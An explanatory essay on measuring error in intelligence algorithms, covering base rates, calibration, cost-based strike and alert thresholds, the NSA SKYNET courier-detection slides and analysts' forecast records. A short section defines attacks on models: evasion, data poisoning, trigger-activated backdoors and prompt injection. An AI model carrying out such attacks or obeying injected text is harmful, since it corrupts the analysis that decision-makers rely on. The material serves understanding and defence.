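# Accuracy in High-Risk Intelligence Work and the Manipulation of Its Algorithms

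## Intelligence work, its algorithms and the basic measures of error

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use algorithms to sort intercepted messages, recognise objects in satellite and drone imagery, score people as possible threats and summarise reports. People act on the results, so a wrong output can lead to a missed attack or a strike on someone who posed no danger. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right, but it can be high even when the system does badly on the few cases that matter. Engineers also normally measure accuracy on data that nobody has tampered with, while in use an opponent has a strong incentive to tamper with the data.

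### From raw collection to a decision

*AI and Expertise*, written by a US counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation of sensing and sense-making. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit sources who have access, and satellites photograph enemy missile sites that military planners cannot inspect.

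The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, divides intelligence work into six steps, called the intelligence cycle: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is moving missile launchers towards the border. In planning, officials make the question a priority. In collection, agencies gather satellite images and intercepted calls. Processing cleans and organises this material so that an analyst can interpret it. In analysis, the analyst compares the images with the calls and writes an assessment of what is probably happening and why. Dissemination delivers the assessment to a commander, who decides whether to move aircraft out of range. In evaluation, the agency then checks whether the assessment was relevant, timely and right.

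In practice, steps in the intelligence cycle repeat, overlap or get skipped, and a striking intercept may go straight to a minister before any analyst has assessed it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* reports that collection, analysis and decision already run continuously in cyber operations. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the cycle with a model in which these activities happen at once. The cycle is still good enough for tracing an error, because that only requires knowing who uses a given output next.

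### Four jobs for an algorithm

Agencies turned to algorithms largely because they collect more than people can look at. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the US agency for satellite imagery, estimated that examining the next twenty years of commercial images by hand would take eight million analysts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts the resulting systems into four functions according to what happens to their output.

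Collection support directs the gathering of new material. A system might use intercepted signals to decide where to point a camera to find or follow a target. A sensor can cover only a limited area at once, so a mistaken lead wastes collection time and misses images of events elsewhere that cannot be recovered later.

Information prioritisation determines what an analyst sees first. Examples include a recommender that picks out reports to suit an analyst's interests and an alarm for intrusions into a computer network. The analyst loses a few minutes when the system wrongly promotes an item, but a wrongly demoted item probably stays unread, and the analyst has no sign that anything is missing. Ish and colleagues think it is easy to put a value on the lost time but not on the unread report.

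Automated analysis changes the material itself, without human supervision. One example is a tool that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted calls. Another is the type of system that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, sought in its MATERIAL programme, which would take a question in English, search documents in other languages and return English summaries. Errors in the output reach the analyst as if they were facts, and a reader who does not know the original language will struggle to catch them. Generative AI has widened this category. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) lists summarising, translating and generating hypotheses among the technology's abilities. The Cipher Brief reports that the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open sources. *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (UjasusiBlog, 2026) reports that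 the agency's deputy director disclosed in April 2026 that the CIA had produced a report written entirely by a machine.

Evaluation support helps managers judge the intelligence process. A system could match reports to national priorities and show which priorities get too little coverage, or it could score finished assessments for objectivity. Its errors then affect which programmes grow and whom the agency promotes. Ish and colleagues warn that if human reviewers checked only a sample of assessments, and a machine with the same error rates now checks all of them, more analysts will be wrongly marked down.

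One product can do several of these jobs. A cyber warning system that also predicts when and how an attack will come both prioritises and analyses, and it can be good at one and poor at the other. The same is true of software that labels vehicles in drone video, the aim of the Pentagon's Project Maven. A wrong label takes only a moment to dismiss if an analyst looks at every marked frame, but it makes the count of enemy vehicles wrong if the labels go straight into that count.

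### Counting the errors

Many of these systems reduce to a yes-or-no classifier that decides, for example, whether an image contains a launcher or whether an item is relevant. Either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 satellite images, 20 of which contain a missile launcher.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
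| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that the system is meant to find, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent. **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the system gets right, 947 of 1,000 (16 sought and 931 harmless), or 94.7 per cent. The **miss rate** is the share of sought cases that the system fails to flag, 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. Engineers often report its complement, **recall**, which is 80 per cent here. The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that were sought, 16 of 65, or about 25 per cent.

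The system in this example is 95 per cent accurate, yet it raises three false alarms for every real find and misses a fifth of the launchers. A program that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent on the same images. Ish and colleagues describe the same problem in a missile warning system. A base is not under attack most of the time, so a system that correctly gives no warning during those periods can have high accuracy even if it misses an attack.

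The miss rate and the false alarm rate together describe the classifier. Precision depends on the base rate as well. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

With the figures above, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 per cent. In a region where one image in five contains a launcher, the same classifier's precision rises to 80 per cent, while its accuracy falls slightly, to 92 per cent. A precision figure from one place therefore does not apply to another where the target is rarer or more common.

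Most classifiers give each case a score and flag those that score above a **threshold**. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but raises more false alarms. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 19 of the 20 launchers but raise 147 false alarms. Accuracy would drop to 85.2 per cent, yet a commander who fears a surprise attack might well prefer the new setting. The best choice also depends on how many flagged items analysts have time to check, as Ish and colleagues show with a numerical model.

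A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a probability of 90 per cent. **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system gives each of 100 images a 90 per cent probability of containing a launcher, and about 90 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, even if the images it scores higher are more likely to contain launchers.

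All these figures rest on **ground truth**, the labels that engineers take as correct when they train or test a system. Somebody had to decide which of the 1,000 images showed a launcher, and a good decoy might have fooled that person too. The test images must also resemble the images the system will process in use, which stops being true as soon as an adversary fields a new model of vehicle. Small tests are also noisy. Ish and colleagues imagine a tank detector that gets 72 of 100 test images right when its true accuracy, over millions of images, is 67.5 per cent. A margin of error helps, but if testers report a separate 95 per cent margin for each of ten types of tank, there can be a 40 per cent chance that at least one true value lies outside its margin.

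A natural minimum standard is that the software should do as well as the analysts now doing the job. But the two can have the same error rate and make different errors. Analysts may struggle with dark images, for example, and software with crowded ones. If one kind of image matters more, the overall error rates will not show which of the two handles it better.

### What an assessment must state

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs how analysts write up their conclusions. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later technical amendments, one of which requires annual training for analysts. The intelligence community's public page, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates the original standards to 2007 and the latest approval to June 2023.

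Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of tradecraft. Several of these standards bear directly on error. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, separate information from assumption and judgment, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgments. Analysts must also make "accurate" judgments. The term here describes a judgment that turns out right and that the reader understands as the writer meant it, not the share of cases an analyst gets right. The directive also warns analysts not to evade hard questions in order to avoid being wrong. This matters when scoring analysts, because the easiest way for them to avoid recorded errors is to predict very little.

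Analysts must distinguish *likelihood* from *confidence* when they express uncertainty. Likelihood is how probable an event is. The directive ties fixed phrases to ranges of probability: almost no chance (1 to 5 per cent), very unlikely (5 to 20), unlikely (20 to 45), roughly even chance (45 to 55), likely (55 to 80), very likely (80 to 95) and almost certain (95 to 99). A parallel set of terms, from "remote" to "nearly certain", covers the same ranges. Confidence reflects the basis for the judgment, which includes the quantity and quality of the source material, the soundness of the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but could write, "The launchers will very likely reach the border this month. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one source."

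The fixed ranges make it possible to check calibration. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the events that an agency calls "likely" should happen. Confidence cannot be checked this way because it is not expressed as a number.

The directive has no separate rule for algorithms, but the duty to describe data and methods plainly covers them. Ish and colleagues raise a difficult hypothetical case in which only a machine processes most of the imagery, and an assessment based on intercepts has no imagery to support it. Whether the lack of images should worry the analyst depends on the machine's miss rate. An analyst who does not know that rate can hardly state an honest level of confidence.

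### When an opponent interferes

Ish and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody attacks the system. If an opponent might attack it, it also matters what they know and which parts of the system they can access or alter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, provides the usual vocabulary for describing both.

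In a *white-box* attack, the opponent knows the whole system, including its design and training data. Researchers study this case to learn how much damage an attack could do at worst. It includes the *adaptive attack*, which an opponent designs with knowledge of the defence. In a *black-box* attack, the opponent knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between, as when the opponent knows the design but not the training data. Secrecy should keep most opponents from querying a military classifier at will, but if an agency adapts a publicly downloadable model, much of the design is already public.

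An opponent's access to a system is separate from its knowledge of that system. An opponent with no way into an agency's computers can still change what a camera records by painting a vehicle or parking it under a net. Photographs posted online may end up in a training set. A language model may summarise web pages, emails and files left for capture, and a person who expects a call to be intercepted can choose their words.

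Four kinds of attack follow from these openings:

- An **evasion attack** alters an input so that a finished system misclassifies it.
- **Data poisoning** corrupts the data from which a system learns.
- A **backdoor**, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in an image.
- **Prompt injection** places text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

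Intelligence services have long dealt with *denial*, which hides the truth, and *deception*, which puts something false in its place. Directive 203 lists both among the factors that analysts should consider when they describe a source. Camouflage nets and dummy tanks are aimed at human observers, who can often be shown the trick afterwards and learn from it. An evasion attack is aimed at a model, and the image may still look normal to the analyst. Poisoning can take place years before the operation it is meant to protect. A trick that works on one copy of a model will also work on every identical copy.

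An opponent can also make error rates a poor guide to performance in the field. In the table, the classifier missed 4 launchers out of 20, so a planner might reasonably expect it to miss about a fifth of them in the field. That holds only if the launchers in the field look like those in the test. An opponent who learns what the four missed launchers had in common can make all the others look the same way. Robust accuracy is intended to measure performance under those conditions. It is the share of cases still classified correctly when an opponent may alter each input within stated limits.

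## Decision theory: accuracy when errors have unequal costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Ish and colleagues illustrate this with a system that earns a dollar for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so its average earnings per case equal its accuracy. That is a fair way to score software if a missed attack and a false alarm do the same harm, but in intelligence work they almost never do. Decision theory accounts for the difference by calculating how probable a threat must be before it is worth acting on.

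### The threshold for acting

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probability that each answer is true. Suppose an attack on an air base has probability *p*, and the commander can either raise the alert or do nothing. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume correct outcomes cost nothing.

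Raising the alert is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)C_FP < *p*C_FN, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

To set the threshold, the commander only needs to decide how many times worse one error is than the other, and doesn't need to put either in dollars. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which also maximises accuracy.

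If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless alert, the commander should raise the alert whenever the probability of an attack is above a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. For cases right at the threshold, this correct policy will produce 1,000 false alerts for every real one.

For a strike, by contrast, a false alarm is the worse error, because it means killing someone who posed no danger. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for firing is 99 per cent. A 30 per cent chance that a truck carries a missile would justify moving aircraft out of its range, but would fall far short of justifying an attack on the truck. A system that reports only "flagged" or "not flagged" cannot support both decisions, because they require different thresholds.

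Even a correct alert uses fuel and deprives people of sleep, but the formula still works if C_FP is the extra cost of a false alarm over correctly doing nothing, and C_FN the extra cost of a miss over a correct alert. Elkan warns that assigned costs can be economically incoherent. This happens, for example, if an aircraft is counted as a loss under "miss" when it is destroyed and as a gain under "correct alert" when it is saved.

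The ratio can also determine which system to use. In the invented test of 1,000 satellite images, 20 of which contained a launcher, the strict setting missed 4 launchers and raised 49 false alarms, while the looser one missed 1 and raised 147. The table compares both settings with flagging no images and flagging every image, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost.

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Strict setting | Looser setting | Flag everything |
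|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **20** | 53 | 148 | 980 |
| 10 | 200 | **89** | 157 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 449 | **247** | 980 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,049 | 1,147 | **980** |

Each of the four policies is best at one of these weightings of misses against false alarms. When a miss is as bad as a false alarm, using the classifier is worse than not using it. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the classifier is again not worth using, because missing even one launcher is worse than looking at everything.

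Other summary measures also weight misses against false alarms, often at a ratio nobody chose. *Balanced accuracy*, for example, gives a correct answer more weight the rarer its class is. A system that maximises it flags every case whose probability exceeds the base rate. If launchers appear in 2 per cent of images, this treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, purely because launchers are rare. Ish and colleagues argue that choosing any single metric implies a judgement about which error is worse, and engineers will then build the system to suit it.

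### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it goes wrong if the stated probability is wrong. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) notes that adjusting the threshold on a calibrated estimate can generally achieve the same result as building the costs into training. A journal article co-written by the engineer Lucas Parra adds that, with enough data, thresholding is optimal if the model can represent the true probabilities. This result does not cover models of the wrong form.

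Suppose a system gives each of 100 people a 99 per cent probability of being a legitimate target, when only 90 of them are. If a wrongful strike costs 99 units and a missed one costs 1, striking all 100 costs 990 units and holding fire costs 90. Because the system is overconfident by nine percentage points, the rule picks the option that costs eleven times as much. In the air base example, the danger is an error at low probabilities. If a system reports 0.05 per cent when the true probability is 0.5 per cent, the base stays off alert even though the true probability is five times the threshold. An error that small would hardly show on a calibration chart.

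A change in the base rate is enough to make a model's scores miscalibrated. Engineers often train on a set with far more positives than the field contains, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. If half the training images contain a launcher, a score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2 per cent of images in the field contain one, multiplying those odds by 0.02/0.98 gives about 0.18 to 1, a probability of roughly 16 per cent. The ranking of the images stays the same, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the problem.

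Verbal probability terms are too coarse for thresholds this extreme. The lowest band in ODNI's scale, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 per cent, which is 10 to 50 times the threshold for alerting the base to an attack.

### SKYNET and the base-rate problem

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented a method for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. Edward Snowden leaked their slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), and The Intercept (2015) published them. The slides contain enough figures to calculate the effect of a very low base rate.

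The analysts had seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. They wanted to find other people who used phones similarly among about 55 million "selectors", the agency's term for identifiers such as phone numbers. These were all the selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts used metadata, which record who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. From these they derived 80 features of each selector's behaviour. According to The Intercept, a related presentation lists signs such as frequent changes of SIM card, phones that only receive calls, and overnight trips.

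To test the method, the analysts left out one courier, trained the system on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that all belonged to innocent people.

Their first detector scored people by how similar their behaviour was to the couriers' average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 or 43 per cent of the random selectors, depending on the features used. A *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut the false alarm rate to 0.18 per cent at the same miss rate. The analysts then added training examples from agency reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only selectors with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

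Across 55 million selectors, even a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent produces about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008 per cent produces about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. The table is based on an assumed 1,000, half of whom the system finds.

| | 0.18% false alarms | 0.008% false alarms | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers found | 500 | 500 | 0 |
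| Innocent selectors flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 10% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 99.82% | 99.991% | 99.998% |

Flagging nobody gives the highest accuracy but finds no couriers. The better classifier is far more informative because it raises the chance of picking a courier from 1 in 55,000 to about 1 in 10. Whether 1 in 10 is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. If an analyst opens a file, the flag is worthwhile on average as long as missing a courier is at least nine times as bad as a needless look. If a flag led to a strike, about nine of every ten people struck would be innocent, whereas a 99 per cent threshold would allow only one in a hundred.

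Precision also depends on the assumed number of couriers. At the lower false alarm rate, it is about 1 per cent if there are 100 couriers and 53 per cent if there are 10,000.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it rests on only seven people. The system can't have found exactly half of them, but if it found three, the 95 per cent interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 10 to 82 per cent. With 1,000 couriers and 4,400 false flags, precision could be anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent. Both ranges assume that the seven are a fair sample of couriers. They are the ones the agency already knew about, possibly because they were less careful than the rest, and couriers who learn what the agency looks for can change their habits.

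The false alarm rate has weaknesses too. A rate of 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is eight selectors. If there were 1,000 couriers in the population, the random sample would include about two of them, and one of the eight "false alarms" might be a real find. The choice of innocent people for the comparison group also matters. According to the slides, the first detector did much worse when this group consisted of selectors that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners.

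With the extra training data, one of the agency's own measures improved and another worsened. The false alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20, but the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of one divided by each courier's place in the ranking, dropped from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The second measure gives most weight to the couriers at the very top of the list.

### What the slides establish about SKYNET

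The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. His job involved travelling to meet militants and calling people who knew them, so his phone records unsurprisingly resembled a courier's.

Zaidan was already on a US watch list, so the system had found a known suspect according to the agency's labels. He and his colleagues said it had flagged a reporter. More phone data cannot settle which description is right. If the watch list includes someone by mistake, the test counts flagging that person as a success. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raises this kind of problem about military claims of accuracy.

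Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both drew attention to the 99,000 possible false flags. Nextgov also relayed a criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. The analysts avoided this for the couriers by holding out each one in turn, but the slides don't show whether they also held out the random selectors. If they did not, the false alarm rates are probably too low, perhaps by a lot, because a random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly. Ball's other objection, reported by SC Magazine, applies either way. He called the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

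The main reply is that the slides describe an experiment, call its results preliminary and say that much remained to be done. There is no sign that the agency treated 99,000 people as terrorists, or even applied that threshold to everyone. The slides show the 500 highest scores, 21 of which belonged to selectors already under surveillance. Picking 500 at random would have produced fewer than one. That is encouraging for the method, although the status of the other 479 is unknown, and being under surveillance is a sign of suspicion but doesn't prove guilt.

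A second presentation also suggests that people reviewed the output. *SKYNET* (2015), a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, lists "analytic triage" as a separate stage after the automated processing. Jim Treinen, an executive at the security company ProtectWise, was guessing as an outsider when he told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to be advisory, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

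Critics have reason to worry about a link to drone strikes. The Intercept reports that the United States often identified drone targets partly through metadata, and quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden as saying, "we kill people based on metadata." But Hayden was describing US practice in general, and the slides do not show that SKYNET's output led to anyone's death. The agency declined to answer detailed questions about the programme. By this arithmetic, acting on the flags alone would have been indefensible, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

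### RAND's model of limited attention

RAND's model is designed for information prioritisation systems, such as a ranking whose top 500 entries go to analysts. It avoids assigning a cost to a miss. Ish and colleagues accept that assigning costs works well in commerce, where an unwanted advertisement costs the price of placing it and a successful one earns the profit on a sale. To assign a cost to an unread intelligence report, someone would have to know how much it would have changed the analyst's assessment, and how much the changed assessment would have influenced a decision-maker.

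So the model treats analyst time as a fixed budget and calculates how many useful items the analyst finds with it. Suppose that *N* items arrive each day, a share *b* of them useful, and the analyst can review *M*. The system has miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The system flags *F* = *N*[*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*] items, which is the useful items it catches plus its false alarms.
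2. The analyst reviews flagged items first, in random order. If *M* is no larger than *F*, the expected number of useful items found is *M* times the precision.
3. If time remains after the flagged items, the analyst picks at random from the unflagged ones. The useful items left there number *Nbm*, scattered among *N* − *F* items, so each extra review has a chance of *Nbm*/(*N* − *F*) of finding one.

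In RAND's example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to review 100. Without help, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. System 1 has 98 per cent accuracy, a recall of 62 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. It flags about 206 images a day, of which 6.2 are useful, a precision of 3 per cent. By reviewing 100 of the flagged images, the analyst finds three useful ones a day. System 2 has 99 per cent accuracy, a recall of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags about 101 images a day, one of them useful, and the analyst finds one a day.

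The less accurate system is therefore three times as useful. Its additional false alarms lower its accuracy, but they matter much less than the useful images it catches. Managers could also use the gain to save time. To keep finding one useful image every ten days, the analyst would need to review 3.3 images a day with System 1 and ten with System 2.

Which system is better can depend on how much time the analyst has. A third system might flag only 50 images, three of them useful. An analyst with time for 40 images would find 2.4 useful ones with this system and 1.2 with System 1. With time for 200, the analyst would find 3.1 with the third system and 6.0 with System 1. A purchasing office that didn't know the size of the team could easily buy the wrong one.

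The model also implies that, under a mild mathematical condition, the system should flag exactly as many items as the analyst can review, so a cut in staff is a reason to reset the threshold. If the system flags more, the analyst draws from a pool that includes weaker candidates, and if it flags fewer, the analyst spends the remaining time searching without help. System 1 flags twice as many images as the analyst can review, so the analyst should find more than three with a stricter setting. Ish and colleagues tested this on a demonstration classifier, a language model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora. With capacity to review 40 per cent of items, the share of useful items found ranged from 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending only on the threshold.

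Ish and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It treats every useful item as equally useful, so a decisive intercept counts the same as a routine report. It omits the fact that analysts can often judge an item from its first lines. It also assumes that items arrive in batches, which suits a morning queue of images better than an intrusion alarm.

The model still implicitly weights the two kinds of error. If the last image the analyst has time for has a 1 per cent chance of being useful, a manager who funds that review but not the next is treating a missed useful image as roughly 99 times as bad as a wasted look. The model's practical advantage is that the manager can set the budget without stating that figure.

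### How much a clean test record proves

All these calculations need error rates, and only a large test can establish that an error rate is low. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

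A hundred trials without error therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is probably below 1 per cent takes 300 error-free trials, and 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the NSA's system had found all seven couriers, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 35 per cent (this figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too high for so few trials).

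Evidence about false alarms is much easier to gather than evidence about misses. An air base can record 3,000 days without an attack in a little over eight years, but it can't record 3,000 attacks. Simulated attacks can help to the extent that they resemble real ones. The trials must also be independent, so 300 frames of the same truck from one drone flight provide far less evidence than 300 separate tests.

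The same limit applies to calibration near the extremes. To confirm that people scored at 99 per cent are legitimate targets 99 per cent of the time, testers would need about 300 such cases without a mistake, and would need to know reliably who each person was.

### Can a wrongful death have a price?

The cost rule is open to a moral objection even if the costs can be measured accurately, because it treats the killing of an innocent person as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If officials judge a wrongful strike to be 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for a strike is 99 per cent. If they come to see a missed target as far more dangerous, so that the ratio falls to 9 to 1, the threshold falls to 90 per cent. If they judge a missed target to be worse than a wrongful strike, the rule can approve killing someone who is more likely innocent than not. The person killed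 has not agreed to the exchange and gains nothing from it. On this view, the killing wrongs that person and should not be weighed against other people's safety.

Defenders of setting a ratio reply that a commander who refuses to name one still acts on one. A commander who fires at 95 per cent and holds fire at 90 is acting as if a wrongful strike were between 9 and 19 times as bad as a missed one. Writing the figure down lets others challenge it. Holding fire can also allow an attack whose victims are just as innocent as those of a wrongful strike. To answer this, objectors need the further premise that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death.

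One way to respect the objection is to set a maximum false alarm rate and then pick the rule with the lowest miss rate among those that stay within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach in the 1930s for testing hypotheses. They proved that the best rule flags a case when the evidence is at least *k* times as probable for a true target as for a harmless person, where *k* is just large enough to keep the false alarm rate within the limit.

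The cost rule can take the same form, with *k* equal to (C_FP/C_FN) × (1 − *b*)/*b*, where *b* is the base rate. Anyone who knows the base rate can work out the cost ratio that a cap implies. When fear of an attack grows, the cost rule lowers the standard of proof for a strike. A cap keeps the limit on false alarms fixed, so the user accepts more misses than the cost rule would allow. The objector wants this rigidity, and it does guard against officials who talk themselves into a lower standard during a crisis. A defender of the cost rule dislikes it because the cap would hold even if the resulting misses were catastrophic.

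RAND's fixed budget of false positives is a similar cap, but the error it limits is wasted time. When the capped error is a death, the choice of what to cap becomes important. Even a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent allows 4,400 false flags among 55 million selectors. Limiting the expected number of false flags to one would require a rate of 1 in 55 million. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/*n* rule would take 165 million innocent test cases without an error, three times the number of selectors the NSA had.

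A cap on the probability of error in each strike fits the moral concern better, because it protects each person whatever the size of the population. A 1 per cent cap gives the same 99 per cent threshold as the 99-to-1 cost ratio. Like the ratio, it depends on calibrated probabilities, which nobody can check without finding out afterwards who was hit.

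## Performance records: how often analysts and fielded systems have been right

Intelligence analysts rarely put numbers on their predictions, and few agencies record whether those predictions came true. The best public evidence on human accuracy comes from a Canadian office whose analysts did use numbers. There is much less evidence on fielded algorithms, and most of it is single percentages reported by journalists.

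### Forecasts by Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made by 15 analysts from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves senior Canadian officials. In internal versions of their reports, they gave each forecast one of nine probabilities ranging from 0/10 to 10/10. One forecast gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division established what had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent of them.

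If any probability above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that the event will happen, the analysts were right 94 per cent of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The analysts were also good at *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Given one event of each kind, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 94 per cent of the time. Senior analysts scored 95 per cent on this measure and junior analysts 91 per cent.

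The study's main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

For the Canadian forecasts this is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016, or 0.074. Someone who gave the base rate every time would score 0.240. The analysts' discrimination, the second term, reduced that by 76 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The two groups answered different questions, so skill may not explain all of the difference.

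The calibration error corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Most of it was underconfidence, meaning that the analysts gave probabilities too close to 50%, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this reflects a professional norm of caution, and argue that overconfidence would usually be worse.

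They also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by moving each to a more extreme point on the office's scale. A 7.5 became a 9, a 9 became a 10, and a 1 became a 0. The typical gap fell to 4.6 points, but they chose the correction using the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The correction would also be dangerous for warning of attacks, because a commander who should raise the alert at a probability of 0.1 per cent would see a zero in place of every 1 in 10.

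Mandel and Barnes later extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They could score 2,013 of these after translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

### Judgments that nobody can score

The 1,514 forecasts make up 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports. A quarter of the judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. Another 15 per cent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". Of the 2,315 plain forecasts, 372 used words too vague to translate into a number, such as "could" or "might", and another 381 had no clear outcome.

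Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out vague forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate. Treating each "could" or "might" as a 50 per cent forecast raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving partial scores to the unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090, both still good. No similar check is possible for the explanations and conditional judgments, though a minister deciding whether to move aircraft to the border needs to know why the neighbour is moving launchers and how it would respond.

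The analysts also chose what to predict, and the score doesn't measure how difficult those predictions were. The roughly 60/40 split in outcomes doesn't show that the questions were demanding, because a set of fairly safe predictions can also have an even split, depending on how the analysts word them. For example, a forecast that a president will *not* win an election counts as an event that happened if the president loses.

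The average Brier score also gives little weight to a disaster because, like accuracy, it counts a missed war the same as a missed cabinet reshuffle. If one of the 1,514 forecasts had put the chance of a surprise attack at 10 per cent and the attack had happened, the average would have risen by about 0.0005.

### Analysts, markets and machines

In a prediction market, people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared a market for US intelligence staff with intelligence reports on the same questions. Because the reports did not give usable probabilities, readers had to estimate what each one implied. These estimates were less accurate than the market's prices.

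The comparison may have measured how people read vague wording more than how well the analysts predicted events. The readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had seen the reports. The probabilities they attributed to the reports also closely followed their own opinions.

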